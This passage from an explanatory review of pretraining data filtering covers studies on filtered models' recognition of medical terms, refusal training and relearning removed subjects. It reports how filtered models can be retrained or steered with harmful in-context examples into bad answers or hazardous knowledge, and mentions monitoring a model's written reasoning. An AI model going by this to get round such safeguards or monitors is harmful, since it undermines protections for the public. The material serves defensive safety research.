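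Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were separating words they had trained on from words they had not. Someone who knows no Greek can tell a page of Greek from a page of English, but not a Greek recipe from a Greek contract. Putnam knew more than this about elms and beeches, since he knew that both were trees. A model that marks "thrombus" as unfamiliar may be unable to classify it as a disease, a drug or a part of the body.

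Invented words would help to test this explanation. Suppose "brenidol" appeared in a sentence about pruning roses, as the name of a garden tool. If a probe trained on a filtered model marked it as medical there, the probe would be detecting unfamiliar words. If the probe marked it as medical only in sentences where someone swallowed it, the model would have some representation of what medicine is about.

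The model trained with token removal could still recognize health questions well enough to learn to refuse them. The researchers trained their largest models to refuse health questions but answer everything else, then tested them on new questions. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

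This result makes sense if the models were relying on unfamiliarity. Medical words stand out after token removal because the model saw hardly any in training. They stand out less after document filtering because the model saw them in documents that passed the filter. The result also means that the information the probe found was available to influence how the model responded, which isn't always true of what probes find.

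A reader has to know how one medical word differs from another, so recognising that a passage is about medicine doesn't help much in reading it. But the poor result on neurology and infectious disease doesn't prove that the models couldn't read. Most people couldn't say which branch of medicine morvate belongs to, but they can still follow a passage that explains what it does.

### Knowledge and tendencies

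Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. One explanation was that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that this explanation applies to tendencies, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge. A model can be rude using words it learned from polite text, and a few examples in the prompt may be enough to show it how. But it can't work out an enzyme's name from the names of other enzymes. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter has a reasonable chance of removing most of them.

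To test the idea, they took two models from one of the earlier studies, each with 1.7 billion weights. One had trained on ordinary text and the other on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was slightly harder to retrain into giving harmful answers, but considerably easier to steer into bad answers with a series of bad examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped both models, although it had removed biology much less durably than filtering had.

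The comparison is suggestive, but the toxic-text models and the biology models also differed in size, training text and filter, so the difference between knowledge and tendencies may not be the only cause. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the result carries over to larger models. The result does agree with Atil and colleagues' finding that an unlearning loss that worked for dangerous knowledge barely reduced toxic language.

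Rathi and Radford offer a related reason why their filtered model could learn to refuse health questions, which is that it only had to recognize unfamiliar words. Toxic remarks differ because they use familiar words in an unpleasant way, and a model gets worse at recognizing this if it has seen few of them.

Reading ability has features of both groups. Like a tendency, a model learns it from text of every kind, which may be why filtering out one subject affects it so little. But reading about a particular science also requires some precise knowledge, at least of what its terms mean, and a thorough filter can remove that knowledge.

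### Teaching the subject afterwards

Filtered models are slow to learn the missing subject, which is good evidence that the facts weren't hidden in their weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this retraining better than models protected by circuit breaking alone, and the researchers estimate that filtering withstood over ten times as much retraining as earlier methods applied to finished models. But 300 million tokens is less than a tenth of 1% of the 550 billion used in the original training.

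Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as an unfiltered model treated with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The two studies used different filters, compared them with different unlearning methods and measured success differently, so their different results aren't surprising.

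Before retraining, the RMU model had the highest loss on medical text, about three times that of the model trained with token removal. Its loss then dropped steeply within a few steps of retraining, while the filtered models improved gradually. A model's initial loss is evidently a poor guide to how much it will have to relearn.

Even when a capable model really doesn't know a subject, it may learn it quickly. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining to catch up, as a share of the computing used to train them originally. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that filtering out a subject mainly delays learning it. Once the missing text was restored, models learned the subject from a few per cent of the tokens on it that a model starting from scratch would need. One of the models tested had seven billion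 weights and had been trained on only about 3% of the usual documents on Rust, a programming language.

These models may have learned quickly because they already understood related subjects, just as a pharmacist can learn a new drug interaction from one sentence. The more a filtered model understands about neighbouring sciences, the better it should understand text about the missing one.

Researchers have tried to slow this down. *DETER* (2026) combines document filtering with pretraining steps that push a model away from medical knowledge, in models with up to about a billion weights. In a model with 113 million weights, the extra steps made medicine harder to teach even without filtering, though they worked better with it. They might also make a model worse at reading about medicine, since gradient ascent, a similar method, had that kind of effect in the experiments on TOFU. AISI, the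 British government's AI Security Institute, reported in October 2026 that filtering was effective and selective in models of proteins, but that its effects might not last through further training.

Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a large enough model could learn a subject filtered out of its training data without further training, from a few examples in its prompt, which a search tool might supply. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject step by step would write down much of its reasoning, which a monitoring program could read.
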